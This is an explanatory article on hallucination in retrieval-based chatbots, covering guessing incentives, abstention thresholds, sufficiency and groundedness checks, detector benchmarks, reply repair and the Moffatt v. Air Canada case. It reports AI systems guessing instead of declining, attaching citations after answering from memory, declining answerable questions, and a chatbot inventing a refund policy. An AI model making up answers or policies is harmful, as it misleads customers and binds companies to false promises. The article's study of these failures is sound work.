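A model that receives no useful passages could reply that it doesn't know. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that models often guess instead because the usual tests reward guessing. Most benchmarks give one point for a correct answer and nothing for a wrong answer or "I don't know", so any guess that might be right has a higher expected score than declining to answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way, and developers train and choose models to do well on such benchmarks.

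Telling a model to answer only if it knows the answer often doesn't stop it from making one up. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Adam Kalai's birthday and told it to respond only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates in three attempts. Birthdays are difficult because no pattern connects them to anything else in the training text. If 20% of the birthdays in that text appear exactly once, Kalai and colleagues expect a model that has completed only the first stage of training to make up at least 20% of birthdays. A shop's private recipe probably doesn't appear in the training text at all.

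They also reject the common view that such errors are inevitable. A program with a calculator and a fixed database of questions and answers, which replies "I don't know" to everything else, would never make anything up. A retrieval chatbot that always declined when its documents lacked the answer would behave much like that program, although it could still misread its documents.

### How confident a model should be before it answers

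Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, a wrong one costs *k* points and declining earns 0. If the model's answer has probability *p* of being correct, the expected score for answering is

*p* × 1 + (1 − *p*) × (−*k*) = *p* − *k*(1 − *p*).

Answering is worthwhile when this is at least 0, the score for declining. Rearranging *p* − *k*(1 − *p*) ≥ 0 gives *p*(1 + *k*) ≥ *k*, and so

*p* ≥ *k*/(*k* + 1).

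With no penalty for errors, *k* is 0 and the threshold is 0, so the best policy is to answer everything. Kalai and colleagues criticise this ordinary scoring. When *k* is 1, a wrong answer loses as many points as a correct one gains, and the threshold is 50%. It is 80% when *k* is 4 and 90% when *k* is 9. A shop might reasonably treat a wrong answer about allergens as 99 times as bad as a right one is good, which would require 99% confidence.

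Kalai and colleagues propose stating the threshold in the test's instructions. The model would be told to answer only if it is more than *t* confident, because a mistake loses *t*/(1 − *t*) points. This is the same rule with *k* = *t*/(1 − *t*). A threshold of 75% gives a penalty of 3 (their paper prints 2, which doesn't match the formula).

The derivation gives declining a score of zero, but when the bot declines a question, the user may call a busy shop instead. If declining loses *c* points, the threshold falls to (*k* − *c*)/(*k* + 1). With *k* = 4 and *c* = 1, the bot should answer at 60% confidence instead of 80%.

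The threshold also depends on accurate confidence figures, meaning that answers given with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time. Kalai and colleagues note that models often have this property after their first stage of training but may lose it in later stages. Even an accurate figure measures only how likely the answer is to be true, not whether the documents support it. A model could be 95% sure that a pizzeria closes on Christmas Day because most do, even if the documents don't say so. A company that wants every answer to come from its documents therefore still needs to check the answer against the passages.

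### How often current models guess

AA-Omniscience (Artificial Analysis, 2025) is a test of 6,000 difficult factual questions on 42 topics that penalises wrong answers but not refusals. At launch, all but three of the models tested were more likely to give a wrong answer than a right one. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is really a guessing rate. It measures how often a model gives a wrong answer instead of declining, among the questions it fails to answer correctly.

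| Model | Guessing rate | Reported |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% | October 2026 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% | October 2026 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 50% | October 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 55% | November 2026 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% | November 2026 |

The November figures come from Artificial Analysis' *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026). Two months earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) had reported a drop from 92% for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to 51% for GPT-6 Astra. Rates can therefore change a lot within one company in a few months, and they don't always fall. The wide spread between companies also suggests that incentives from common benchmarks are only part of the explanation, since all these developers face much the same ones.

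A model's guessing rate covers only the questions it doesn't answer correctly, so a model with a high rate can still be right in most of its answers. Gemini 4 Carbon answers 58% of the questions correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest, or about 5% of all questions. Claude Opus 5.5 scores 48 to Carbon's 54 on an index that appears to subtract the percentage of wrong answers from the percentage of right ones. Its score and guessing rate together imply about 65% right and 17% wrong, so it seems to get more questions right than Carbon but also far more wrong. If the index subtracted four points for each percentage point of wrong answers instead of one, Carbon would score about 40 and Opus about −4.

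The models answered these questions from memory, without a knowledge base. Retrieved passages can change their behaviour, sometimes for the worse. *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) compared models with and without retrieved text. Claude 3.5 Sonnet declined 84.1% of questions without it and 52% with it. Gemini 1.5 Pro went from 100% to 18.6%, while GPT-4o barely changed, from 34.4% to 31.2%. Some of the drop is an improvement, since the passages did answer some of the questions. But when the passages were not enough, the models tended to give wrong answers more often than they declined, especially if a question required combining several facts. Joren and colleagues suggest that any related text makes a model more confident. These models are now old, so the rates are out of date, but the effect is a good reason to test a chatbot with its own documents rather than rely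 on a published guessing rate.

### Why a similarity score is not enough

The check that needs the least computation uses the similarity scores the search has already calculated. If no passage scores above a cut-off, the bot declines without calling the model. This catches questions unrelated to anything in the documents, such as one about car insurance.

It would probably not catch the recipe. A question about how to make a Margherita is close in meaning to the Margherita's menu entry, so that entry would score well. The score roughly measures whether two texts share a topic, and a passage can be on topic without containing the fact the customer wants.

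Take the question "Is the Margherita gluten-free?" and three possible passages:

- "Is the Margherita gluten-free? Please ask our staff."
- "Margherita: tomato, mozzarella and basil."
- "We make all our dough with wheat flour."

The first passage would probably score highest because it repeats the question, but it doesn't answer it. The third answers the question without mentioning Margheritas or gluten, so it could easily score lowest. Raising the cut-off would then remove the only useful passage first, while lowering it would let in more passages that merely share a subject with the question. The right cut-off also depends on the embedding model, so a developer who changes the model has to set it again.

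A cut-off is still worth having because it takes almost no compute and stops the clearest cases, but it can't show that the documents contain an answer.

### Asking a judge whether the passages suffice

A more direct test uses a language model to judge whether the passages contain enough information to answer the question. Joren and colleagues define passages as sufficient if some plausible answer to the question exists given the information in them. The check doesn't require the correct answer, so it can run before the chatbot writes a reply.

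Their definition allows the judge to combine facts but not to invent connections. A passage that gives New York as the birthplace of Bob's mother doesn't establish where Bob was born. A passage that places Ali in Paris isn't enough to identify the country, because there is also a Paris in Texas. If the passage also mentions that Ali took a train from Paris to Marseille, the judge can infer that the country is France.

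The definition also counts passages as sufficient when the answer they contain is wrong. Otherwise, the judge would need to know the correct answer in advance. Last year's menu would therefore pass this check, so the system still needs expiry dates.

Joren and colleagues tested judges on 115 deliberately hard cases, many with closely related but insufficient passages. The best judge, Gemini 1.5 Pro with one worked example in its prompt, was right in 93% of cases. Its published precision and recall imply that 62 cases were sufficient and 53 were not, and that it made four mistakes in each group. FLAMe, a smaller and cheaper judge, was right in 87.8% of cases but marked about 10 of the 53 insufficient ones as sufficient. This mistake is more dangerous than rejecting a sufficient case, because the chatbot then answers without enough information.

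Even the better judge would annoy customers if most questions were answerable. Suppose the passages fail to answer 50 of 1,000 questions. At the same error rates, the judge would stop about 46 of those, but also about 61 of the 950 that the bot could have answered, so more than half of its refusals would be mistakes. A shop would probably do better, because ordinary questions about a pizzeria should be easier than these test cases and current models are stronger. The shop should measure both error rates on its own questions before turning the check on.

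Refusing whenever the judge finds the passages insufficient also blocks some correct answers. In the 2024 tests, leading models still answered 35–62% of such questions correctly. Sometimes they knew the answer from training, or the passages filled a gap in their knowledge. Other correct answers were lucky guesses, for instance on yes-or-no questions, where a guess has a 50% chance of being right. How much a strict rule loses therefore depends on what the chatbot is for. A general assistant would lose useful answers, but a shop shouldn't count it as a loss when the rule blocks a lucky guess that there is "no milk in the dough".

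As a compromise, Joren and colleagues trained a small statistical model to predict wrong answers from the judge's verdict and the answering model's own estimate of its chance of being right. The developer then sets the predicted risk above which the system declines to answer. Compared with using the answering model's confidence alone, this raised the share of given answers that were correct by 2–10%, depending on the model and the data. The judge's verdict added nothing in one case, an open model tested on a hard set of multi-step questions. The researchers also tried training models to write "I don't know" in suitable cases, but those models still gave wrong answers more often than they declined.

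### Planting questions with known gaps

A company can test the whole chatbot before launch by asking it questions that the documents don't answer. Any reply other than a refusal counts as a failure, even if it's true. The test shows how the chatbot behaves when it has no evidence, but it doesn't stop bad replies to real customers.

Do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026), in *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, used this method in August 2026 on three commercial products from CustomGPT.ai, OpenAI and Google. They took 1,000 short factual questions from a public benchmark, collected one web document for each, and gave all three products the same documents. They found that 18 of the documents didn't contain the answer, and kept the matching questions as the unanswerable ones. Each product answered the full set three times, which gave 54 trials per product on unanswerable questions. Three language models from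 different companies graded the answers without knowing which product had written them.

| Product | Correct when it answered | Answered an unanswerable question | Declined an answerable question |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 98.0% | 22.2% (12 of 54) | About 2% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 97.5% | 16.7% (9 of 54) | About 10% |
| Google Gemini | 97.0% | 98.1% (53 of 54) | Under 1% |

The last column is calculated from the published refusal counts. A buyer comparing only accuracy would see almost no difference between the products, even though Google's almost never declined to answer.

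The Gemini product gave 53 answers to questions the documents couldn't answer, and 33 of them were factually correct. The model had evidently learned those facts in training. The other 20 were wrong, an error rate of 38%, compared with 3% for its answers overall. According to Do Rosario and colleagues, the problem will probably be worse with private documents, where a model hasn't learned the right answer in training. This seems likely, but their experiment used public facts and didn't test it.

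All three researchers work for CustomGPT.ai, one of the vendors. They published their logs, and their own product did not come first on their main score. After the test, they found that the products had received different instructions. The OpenAI and Google products received a prompt to rely on the documents, with wording for declining, but CustomGPT.ai's product never received the part about declining. If anything, this probably hurt CustomGPT.ai's product. The Gemini product answered 53 of 54 unanswerable questions even though it had an instruction about when to decline.

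The small number of unanswerable questions is a more serious limit. The difference between CustomGPT.ai and OpenAI is about one question in 18 and could easily be chance, but the gap between those two and Google's product is far too large to be chance. Google's product ran on Gemini 3 Flash with minimal reasoning. That model is older and cheaper than Gemini 4 Argon and Carbon, which guess less than any others in Artificial Analysis's test, so the result applies to one configuration and not to Google's current models.

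A company's own test set should be larger, because a bot that correctly declines all of 50 planted questions could still have a true failure rate as high as about 6%. The questions should also resemble the documents, since a cooking bot that declines to discuss car insurance may still invent a recipe. Developers can use real customer questions, temporarily removing the answers from the knowledge base after checking that no other document contains them.

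### Declining when the answer was there

CustomGPT.ai's product declined 289 times on questions that the documents did answer. In 258 of those cases its search had returned no sources, so the model never received the document with the answer. In the other 31 it had sources and still declined. According to Do Rosario and colleagues, declining after an empty search is correct behaviour, because it lowers accuracy but not trust. For the customer it is still a failure, because the documents contained the answer and the bot didn't give it.

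Attached sources do not reliably indicate a correct answer either. The CustomGPT.ai and Gemini products together gave 134 wrong answers to answerable questions, nearly all with sources attached. A rule that declines only when the search finds nothing would have stopped almost none of them. The researchers also checked the retrieved text in pilot runs. In about a third of the CustomGPT.ai product's failures, that text contained the answer, but the product had declined or answered incorrectly.

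Whether declining to answer helps a product's ranking depends on the penalty for wrong answers. With a four-point penalty, CustomGPT.ai's product came last of the three because it declined so often. With a nine-point penalty, it overtook Google's Gemini product, but only because 33 correct answers that Gemini gave from memory were counted as errors. A company therefore has to decide whether it objects to all unsupported answers or only to false ones before it can say which product is better.

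Searching again before declining could recover some of the lost answers. The system can rephrase the question, raise *k*, or both, and then run the sufficiency check on the new passages. Joren and colleagues suggest using their judge this way but did not test it. The extra search delays only the replies to questions the bot was about to decline, and a customer would probably rather wait a few seconds than phone the shop. If the second search also finds nothing, the question is worth saving for whoever maintains the documents, because they may lack a page on the topic.

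## Statements the retrieved passages do not support

Suppose a customer asks the pizzeria's bot whether the Margherita is gluten-free. The search returns "We make all our dough with wheat flour", and the bot replies, "Yes, it's gluten-free." The mistake appears only when the model writes its answer. The document was right, the search found it, and a check on whether the passages were enough to answer the question would have passed.

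Groundedness checking, also called faithfulness checking, tests whether every factual statement in the reply follows from a retrieved passage.

Models depart from their passages because they generate each word from their training as well as from the text they are given, and a familiar phrase can override what the passage says. The customer's wording can also cause unsupported statements. In *How Much Do Legal RAG Systems Still Hallucinate?*, Das, Abualhaija and Bianculli (2026) tested eight legal assistants, some with questions built on a false assumption. One question asked how the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, requires companies to submit their assessments to a public registry. The GDPR has no such requirement, but many of the assistants accepted the premise and explained how. On GDPR questions written by a legal expert, one assistant built on GPT-5 made unsupported statements in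 8 of 26 answers to false-premise questions and 5 of 32 answers to general ones. The samples are small, but a shop with no student discount should expect the same problem when a customer asks, "How do I claim the student discount?"

### Five ways to depart from a passage

| Departure | Passage | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| Contradiction | "We make all our dough with wheat flour." | "Our dough is gluten-free." |
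| Addition | "Margherita: tomato, mozzarella and basil." | "The mozzarella comes from Naples." |
| Dropped condition | "Large pizzas are 20% off on Tuesdays." | "Large pizzas are 20% off." |
| Wrong combination | "The Funghi costs $14." "The Diavola is our spiciest pizza." | "Our spiciest pizza costs $14." |
| Citation that doesn't support its sentence | A page about the delivery area | "We close at 10 pm", with a link to that page |

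Most researchers count two kinds of unsupported statements, those that contradict the retrieved passages and those that add to them. RAGTruth, the most widely used test set for this problem, divides each kind into evident and subtle cases, according to *Evidence Graph Consistency in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026). It contains 17,790 replies that six language models wrote to 2,965 prompts (*Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution*, 2025). People marked the unsupported words in each reply, and 29.6% of the replies to questions had at least one. The models date from 2023, so that figure is weak evidence about current models.

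A dropped condition is easy to miss because every word of the reply appears in the passage. The reply is still wrong, because a customer who reads it on Friday would expect something the shop offers only on Tuesday.

Wrong combinations of passages often look as well supported as correct ones. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection*, give an example from a report on an Olympic water polo match. The passage broke off mid-sentence, with the American team "scoring on 3". The model answered that the team had scored on 3 of its 5 extra-player shots. Another passage gave the final score as 5–4, which may be where the 5 came from, but neither passage gave the number of extra-player shots the team took.

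An answer can be correct even when its citations don't support it, as *Do LLM Attribution Metrics Transfer?* (2026) notes. *Cited but Unused* (2026) cites a 2023 audit by Nelson Liu and colleagues, in which the cited sources fully supported only about half of the sentences from AI search engines.

A model may cite a page that supports its sentence without having used that page to write it. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports earlier work in which up to 57% of citations were added after the fact. The model answered from memory, then attached a document that seemed to match. A customer who follows the link won't mind this if the page supports the answer. It matters more to the developer, because a model that answers from memory will sometimes cite a page that doesn't match when it can't find one that does.

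A program can test support by comparing each sentence only with the passage it cites, as *VeriCite* (2025) does with an entailment model. A language model can also do this. In *FACTUM* (2026), Llama-3.1-70B, an older open model, agreed with human assessors on such judgements almost as well as they agreed with each other (0.68 against 0.71, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The amount of text cited also matters to readers. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) observe in *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* that a cited paragraph can bury the evidence in irrelevant text, while a single cited sentence can leave out what a reader needs to confirm the claim.

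### Grounded is not the same as true

A groundedness check passes a reply that repeats an inaccurate passage, such as one from last year's menu. It can also reject a true answer. Suppose the shop now closes at 10, but the index still holds a page that lists 11. If the model learned the new hours in training and answered 10, the check would flag a contradiction.

*Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* (Bouke, 2026) recommends showing the passage next to the answer so that a person can judge the source too. This helps an employee who knows the old hours are out of date, but not a customer, who has no way to tell.

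The check also rejects some statements that are true and harmless. The labelling guide of Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues includes an answer about the film *Toy Story 5* that correctly calls Pete Docter the chief creative officer of Pixar. This statement is labelled "not mentioned" because the article never gave his title. The guide does allow inference and paraphrase, so an article saying that a company will "pick, pack, ship" products supports the statement that it handles fulfilment logistics. The guide also allows general knowledge of what terms mean, so "wheat flour" can contradict "gluten-free" even if the word "gluten" never appears.

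### The check, step by step

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *RT4CHART*, describe a full version of the procedure and illustrate it with a subscription service. The retrieved text has four sentences:

1. Only the free-trial plan is eligible for a promotional extension.
2. Only new users are eligible, and they must verify their identity first.
3. The free trial lasts 14 days.
4. Eligible users may request one extension of seven days.

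The bot's reply to a question about the free trial puts all its facts in one sentence. A language model first splits the reply into claims that each make sense alone and can be true or false independently. "It costs $12" has to become "The Margherita costs $12", or the next step can't test it. The model must keep words such as "not", "only" and "up to", because dropping them changes the claim. It is given the reply but not the passages, so that the evidence can't influence how it words the claims. Greetings and remarks like "I hope this helps" don't need checking because they make no claims.

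Yu and colleagues then cut the retrieved text into overlapping windows and ask a language model whether each window supports or contradicts each claim. The windows are two sentences long in the illustration and were 25 sentences long in their experiments. A claim counts as contradicted if any window contradicts it, and as supported if at least one window supports it and none contradicts it. Finally, the model judges each claim again against the whole text, using the first result only as a hint about where to look.

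| Claim in the reply | Label | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| The policy applies to all users | Contradicted | Sentence 2 |
| Verification is not required | Contradicted | Sentence 2 |
| The free trial lasts 14 days | Supported | Sentence 3 |
| Verified new users can get one 7-day extension of the trial | Supported | Sentences 1, 2 and 4 |
| The trial includes priority email support | Not mentioned | None |

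The fourth claim shows why the second check is useful. Its support is spread over three sentences, and no two-sentence window contains all of them, so the first round labels the claim "not mentioned". The model finds the support only when it is given the whole text.

The last step combines the labels into a verdict on the reply. Yu and colleagues fail the whole reply if even one claim is labeled "contradicted" or "not mentioned".

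Checking five claims against three windows takes 15 judgements, and the second look takes 5 more. An alternative that takes less computation is to give a model the passages and the reply in one prompt and ask it to mark what is unsupported. On 408 RAGTruth replies with corrected labels, the single prompt caught 63.0% of the bad replies and the full procedure caught 71.8%, at about the same precision. The full procedure was much better at finding the faulty words, scoring 0.404 against 0.081 on a measure of overlap with the words people had marked. A team that only wants to block bad replies could reasonably start with the single prompt, but to correct a reply, it needs to know which claim is wrong. With five short passages, everything would also fit in one window, and the first round would add little.

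Claims that drop a condition from the passage are the hardest for the labelling step to judge. For example, a passage that offers 20% off large pizzas only on Tuesdays doesn't support the claim "Large pizzas are 20% off." A language-model judge may well pass the claim anyway, since Peng and colleagues found that accepting partial compliance is a typical mistake for such judges. It probably helps to ask the judge whether the passage supports the claim *as broadly as it is stated*, and to include a few examples of missing conditions in the prompt.

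### The faithfulness score and what it hides

Many tools report a single number for each reply:

faithfulness = supported claims / all claims

Suppose a reply about the Margherita makes four claims. The retrieved passages support the claims that it has tomato, mozzarella and basil, that it costs $12, and that the shop delivers it, but they contradict the claim that it is gluten-free. Three of the four claims are supported, so the score is 0.75.

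If the last claim were instead "the chef's grandmother invented it", which no passage mentions, the score would still be 0.75, although the original claim could make someone ill and this one is only embellishment. Adding six correct facts about toppings and opening hours to the original reply would raise its score to 0.9. With a threshold of 0.8, the check would block the short reply and pass the long one, even though both contain the same dangerous claim.

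Averages over many replies hide errors in the same way. The best legal assistant that Das and colleagues tested on the GDPR combined keyword search with GPT-5. Only 1.5% of its claims were unsupported, a faithfulness of 98.5%. But it made almost 18 claims per answer, and 20.1% of its answers contained at least one unsupported claim. If each claim had an independent 1.5% chance of being unsupported, we would expect about 1 − 0.985¹⁸ ≈ 24% of answers to contain one, so most of the gap between the two figures comes from the number of claims per answer. Half of the affected answers had exactly one unsupported claim.

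Das and colleagues also report the rate of claims that the evidence contradicts, which would be a better guide to danger. But for several assistants tested on a French-language civil code, that rate is higher than the combined rate for contradicted and unmentioned claims. This is impossible if both rates come from the same labels, so the split between contradicted and unmentioned claims is not reliable.

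It makes more sense for a guardrail to judge a reply by its worst claim than by the average across its claims. A shop might block any claim the passages contradict, block claims about ingredients or allergies that the passages don't mention, and allow unmentioned claims about minor matters such as the chef's family. For prices, the guardrail should check for an exact match with the menu table rather than judge whether the meaning agrees. The faithfulness score is still useful for comparing two versions of a chatbot over thousands of replies, as long as it is reported with the share of flawed replies.

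### Four kinds of detector

| Detector | Input | Output | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entailment model | One claim and one passage, or all of them | Scores for support and, in some models, contradiction | One run of a small model per pair |
| Token-level detector | Question, passages and reply | A mark on each unsupported word | One run of a small model per reply |
| Repeated sampling | The reply and several fresh replies to the same question | A score for disagreement | Several more replies, plus the comparisons |
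| LLM judge | Passages, reply and a written rule | A verdict, with reasons or quotations if asked | One call to a large model per reply or per claim |

An entailment model checks whether a claim follows from a passage. It handles a claim like "The Margherita costs $12" easily, but has more trouble when the support is spread across several passages and it is given them one at a time. MiniCheck, a fact-checking model of this type, did better in Bouke's tests when it was given all the passages together.

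A token-level detector is a small model trained on replies in which people have marked the unsupported words. It is fast and locates the unsupported words, but it provides no evidence for its results, and the careful labels needed to train it are scarce. According to *CORTEX* (2026), RAGTruth is the only public set of RAG replies with human labels detailed enough to test such detectors.

Repeated sampling assumes that a model's inventions vary between attempts, while facts it has learned stay the same. In one version, SelfCheckGPT, the model answers the question ten more times, and a judge decides whether each new answer supports the original. A yes counts as 0, a no as 1 and an unclear case as 0.5, and the score is the average. If the original answer is "wood-fired oven" and most of the new ones are "gas oven", the score is high. If every answer is "wood-fired" because that is what most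 pizzerias' websites say, the score is zero and the invention passes. This is an odd test for a chatbot with documents, because it mostly measures the model's consistency rather than its agreement with the passages.

Bouke tested several detectors on the same 600 RAGTruth replies. The figure below is the chance that a detector scores a random unsupported sentence as more suspicious than a random supported one, so guessing would give 0.5.

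| Detector | Ranking score | Computation per sentence (billion operations) |
|---|---|---|
| Entailment model, one passage at a time | 0.721 | Not given |
| Likelihood comparison with a small model | 0.717 | 429 |
| MiniCheck, all passages together | 0.831 | 717 |
| LLM judge with 14 billion parameters | 0.853 | 20,376 |

The second row is Bouke's own method, which needs no labels and no trained checker. A small language model calculates how probable each word of a finished sentence is, once with the passages in its input and once without them:

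gap = average over the words of [log *p*(word | passages) − log *p*(word | no passages)]

One check compares the probability a model assigns to a sentence with and without the retrieved passages. If the sentence came from the passages, removing them makes it much less probable. A small drop suggests that it did not come from them. The check works less well on short factual answers, because a model can often predict them from memory even when the passages support them.

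MiniCheck seems more efficient, since it came close to the judge with about a twenty-eighth of the computation. On meeting summaries, though, the judge scored 0.881 and MiniCheck 0.788, so MiniCheck's advantage depends on the kind of text.

Published figures for the same method can vary widely between studies. Yu and colleagues found that SelfCheckGPT caught 16.7% of bad replies and never flagged a good one. Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues tested versions that caught over 90% of the bad question-answering replies in RAGTruth, but only about 21% of the replies those versions flagged were bad. The two teams used different thresholds, labels and numbers of samples. A company can't take a threshold from another paper and expect the same results.

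### Real errors are harder to find than planted ones

Error detectors can get misleadingly high scores on test sets made by telling a language model to write wrong answers. Such test sets are convenient to build because nobody has to read the answers to know which are wrong. In May 2026, Chen, Padmanabhan and colleagues reported that a small model trained to detect errors scored an F1 of 0.996 on HaluEval, which was made this way. Neither it nor any other detector in the study reached 0.7 on replies with errors that models had made naturally.

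The TRIVIA+ test set has 3,224 replies to questions about Wikipedia articles, web pages and medical documents. Eighteen trained annotators labelled every sentence as supported, contradicted, not mentioned or supplementary (a remark with no bearing on the question). In the first round, two annotators read each sentence, and up to four more joined if they disagreed. The strictest label in a reply decided whether the whole reply counted as unfaithful, and 35% of replies did. A single annotator was right about 77% of the time, and two who agreed were right 89% of the time.

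The judge, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a carefully written prompt, caught about four in five of the bad replies (recall 0.821), but about four in ten of the replies it flagged were good (precision 0.601). Those figures imply that it flagged about 29% of the good replies. Its F1 of 0.694 was the best in the study, though flagging every reply would have scored about 0.52.

Every detector did worse on long passages. The judge scored 0.722 on texts of 1,000 to 5,000 characters and 0.621 on longer ones. The trained model fell from 0.702 to 0.504. Five thousand characters is roughly two pages, which is more than a pizzeria's bot would normally retrieve but not much for an insurer's. Sending the judge only the passages relevant to each claim might avoid some of the loss, but it could also leave out the evidence.

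The replies in TRIVIA+ are somewhat unlike a live chatbot's because the researchers, to find more errors, kept questions on which one model's answer shared few words with the reference answer. The replies also came from old models (Gemma-7b, Mixtral 8x7B and an unnamed commercial model released in 2024), and the judge was of the same generation.

### How judges from late 2026 do

*Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2026) tested newer judges on 2,675 RAGTruth replies that answered questions, summarised text, or described a business from a data record. People had found unsupported content in 943 of the replies. Two of the judges, Jev and Perplexity's Decider, are the cheap decision models that Rao and Callison-Burch tested.

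| Judge | Bad replies missed | Good replies flagged | Cost for all replies | Time per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 5.9% | 28.8% | $10.97 | 2.0 seconds |
| Jev | 20.6% | 14.4% | $0.22 | 0.28 seconds |
| Perplexity Decider | 31.5% | 3.2% | $0.09 | 0.34 seconds |

Averaged over good and bad replies, all three are right about 82.6% of the time, so a buyer who saw only that number would think them interchangeable. GPT-6 Sol misses very few bad replies but would interrupt more than a quarter of good conversations. The Decider almost never interrupts but lets nearly a third of the bad replies through. GPT-6 Sol is clearly preferable for questions about allergies, and the Decider for a bot that mostly gives directions to the shop, especially as most live replies are good and GPT-6 Sol's false alarms would soon outnumber its real ones.

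Having the Decider pass its least confident cases to Jev, another cheap judge, raised average accuracy slightly, to 84.6%, at a few hundredths of GPT-6 Sol's cost. Confidence is a weaker guide to which of GPT-6 Sol's own decisions are wrong. Across five kinds of error, its confidence was at least 90% in 88% of its decisions, and those decisions included 69% of its mistakes.

Some of the detections counted as false alarms for GPT-6 Sol may be real errors that the first annotators missed. Yu and colleagues report that when annotators rechecked 408 RAGTruth replies, the number of marked errors rose from 86 to 865. They then corrected the labels for all the test replies and found 1.68 times as many cases as before.

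Bad labels are probably not the whole explanation, however. On the corrected set, the open model GLM-4.7 caught 99.2% of the bad replies with the procedure described above, but only 66.3% of its alarms were right. The older and weaker GPT-4o mini caught fewer bad replies, but 78.1% of its alarms were right. *LEMON* (2026) describes the same tendency in Qwen2.5-32B, whose mistakes were mostly false alarms and only rarely missed errors. Models told to look for unsupported statements seem inclined to report them even when there are none. The corrected labels aren't neutral either, because Yu and colleagues, who made them, used a language model to choose which replies to re-examine and then tested their own method on the result.

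### Repairing a flagged reply

When a check flags an unsupported claim, the system can delete the claim, replace it with words from the source, have a model rewrite it, search again for evidence, or decline to answer. Most flawed replies contain only one or two unsupported claims, so blocking every flagged reply would discard much correct text.

*Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, August 2026) compared the first three. A trained detector flagged 916 of RAGTruth's 2,700 test replies. The program split the flagged replies into 7,926 claims, and a language model estimated how likely it was that the source supported each one. The 3,014 claims with estimates below 50% went to repair.

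One of these claims gave the date of a woman's arrest and added that she could face 15 years in prison. The source mentioned the possible prison term but not the date. Deleting the claim removes both facts. Replacement substitutes the source's own sentence about the prison term, and the rewrite leaves out the arrest. Before accepting a replacement or rewrite, the program checked it for numbers, dates and names that were absent from the source, and tested again whether the source supported it. Only 913 of the model's 1,686 proposed rewrites passed. If a rewrite failed, the program tried replacement, and if that failed too, it deleted the claim.

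Three language models then judged whether each repaired reply still contained unsupported statements. Some of these percentages are derived from the published differences.

| Repair | Text kept | Still faulty, by Qwen | By Llama | By Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 93.6% | 91.4% | 99.2% |
| Delete | 64.3% | 54.4% | 65.3% | 95.0% |
| Replace, or else delete | About 75% | 61.9% | 69.1% | 96.4% |
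| Rewrite, or else replace or delete | 80.1% | 65.2% | 70.5% | 97.7% |

All three judges ranked the methods in the same order, with deletion first. This is partly because the measure favors replies that say less, since they have fewer chances to be wrong. An empty reply would score perfectly. Nobody measured whether the shortened replies still answered the question. Keeping more text isn't always better either. In one case, the program replaced an unsupported claim about a restaurant's ambience with a sentence about its overwhelming menu, and this counted as text kept.

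The absolute rates are hard to believe. Gemma flagged nearly every reply, and even Qwen flagged 74.4% of the unrepaired replies that human annotators had considered clean. The experiment does establish the ranking, and it shows that many replies would still fail a strict judge after one round of repair.

A bigger worry for a shop is damage to good replies. The program edited 83.5% of the 176 flagged replies that annotators had marked as clean. The model that tested individual claims caught 85.8% of the unsupported ones, but annotators had marked only 40.1% of the claims it flagged as unsupported. RAGTruth's missing labels account for some of this, so some of the edits may have been improvements. The models were also old and fairly small, and a current judge should make fewer needless cuts. The detector also missed 203 faulty replies, which the program therefore had no chance to repair.

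A needless cut can do more harm than the original error. If the bot correctly writes, "Large pizzas are 20% off, but only on Tuesdays", and the check wrongly flags the second half, deleting it leaves a false offer. The program should therefore recheck the whole edited reply and remove a statement and its conditions together or not at all.

The experiment didn't test searching again or declining to answer, but the label suggests when each is worth trying. If the retrieved passages don't mention a claim, a passage that does may still exist, and the claim makes a good search query. For example, if the bot says the shop takes cash and no passage mentions cash, a second search for "cash payment" might find the right page. If a passage contradicts the claim, searching again is less useful, but the system can give the model that passage and ask it to correct the sentence. For a pizza's ingredients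 or anything to do with allergies, a company would do better to allow at most one correction before passing the customer to a member of staff.

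## False promises about prices, refunds and company rules

A bot that writes "Large pizzas are 20% off" and leaves out "only on Tuesdays" has also made an offer in the shop's name. A customer who orders large pizzas on a Friday because of that offer will expect the discount and may have a legal claim to it. If the bot can take orders, it may apply the discount before anyone at the shop notices.

Customers are unlikely to spot such a mistake, since they normally look to the shop itself for its prices. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) says that an invented policy sent through the company's own support channel "looks like the real thing". *The Bot Gave Away the Store* relates this to apparent authority, the legal doctrine that can bind a company to what its agent says if the company's own conduct led a reasonable customer to rely on that agent. A chatbot with the company's branding and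 an official customer-service role could well meet that test.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a dispute over a few hundred dollars decided by the Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body in British Columbia. According to the decision, on the day Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares. The chatbot replied that customers who "have already travelled" could apply for the lower fare "within 90 days of the date your ticket was issued", but it linked to a page that ruled out applications after travel.

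Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the reduction within a week. In February 2023, an airline employee admitted that the bot had used "misleading words" but pointed to the link. The airline did not pay the refund.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". Rivers thought the chatbot was part of the website and the airline was responsible for all of it.

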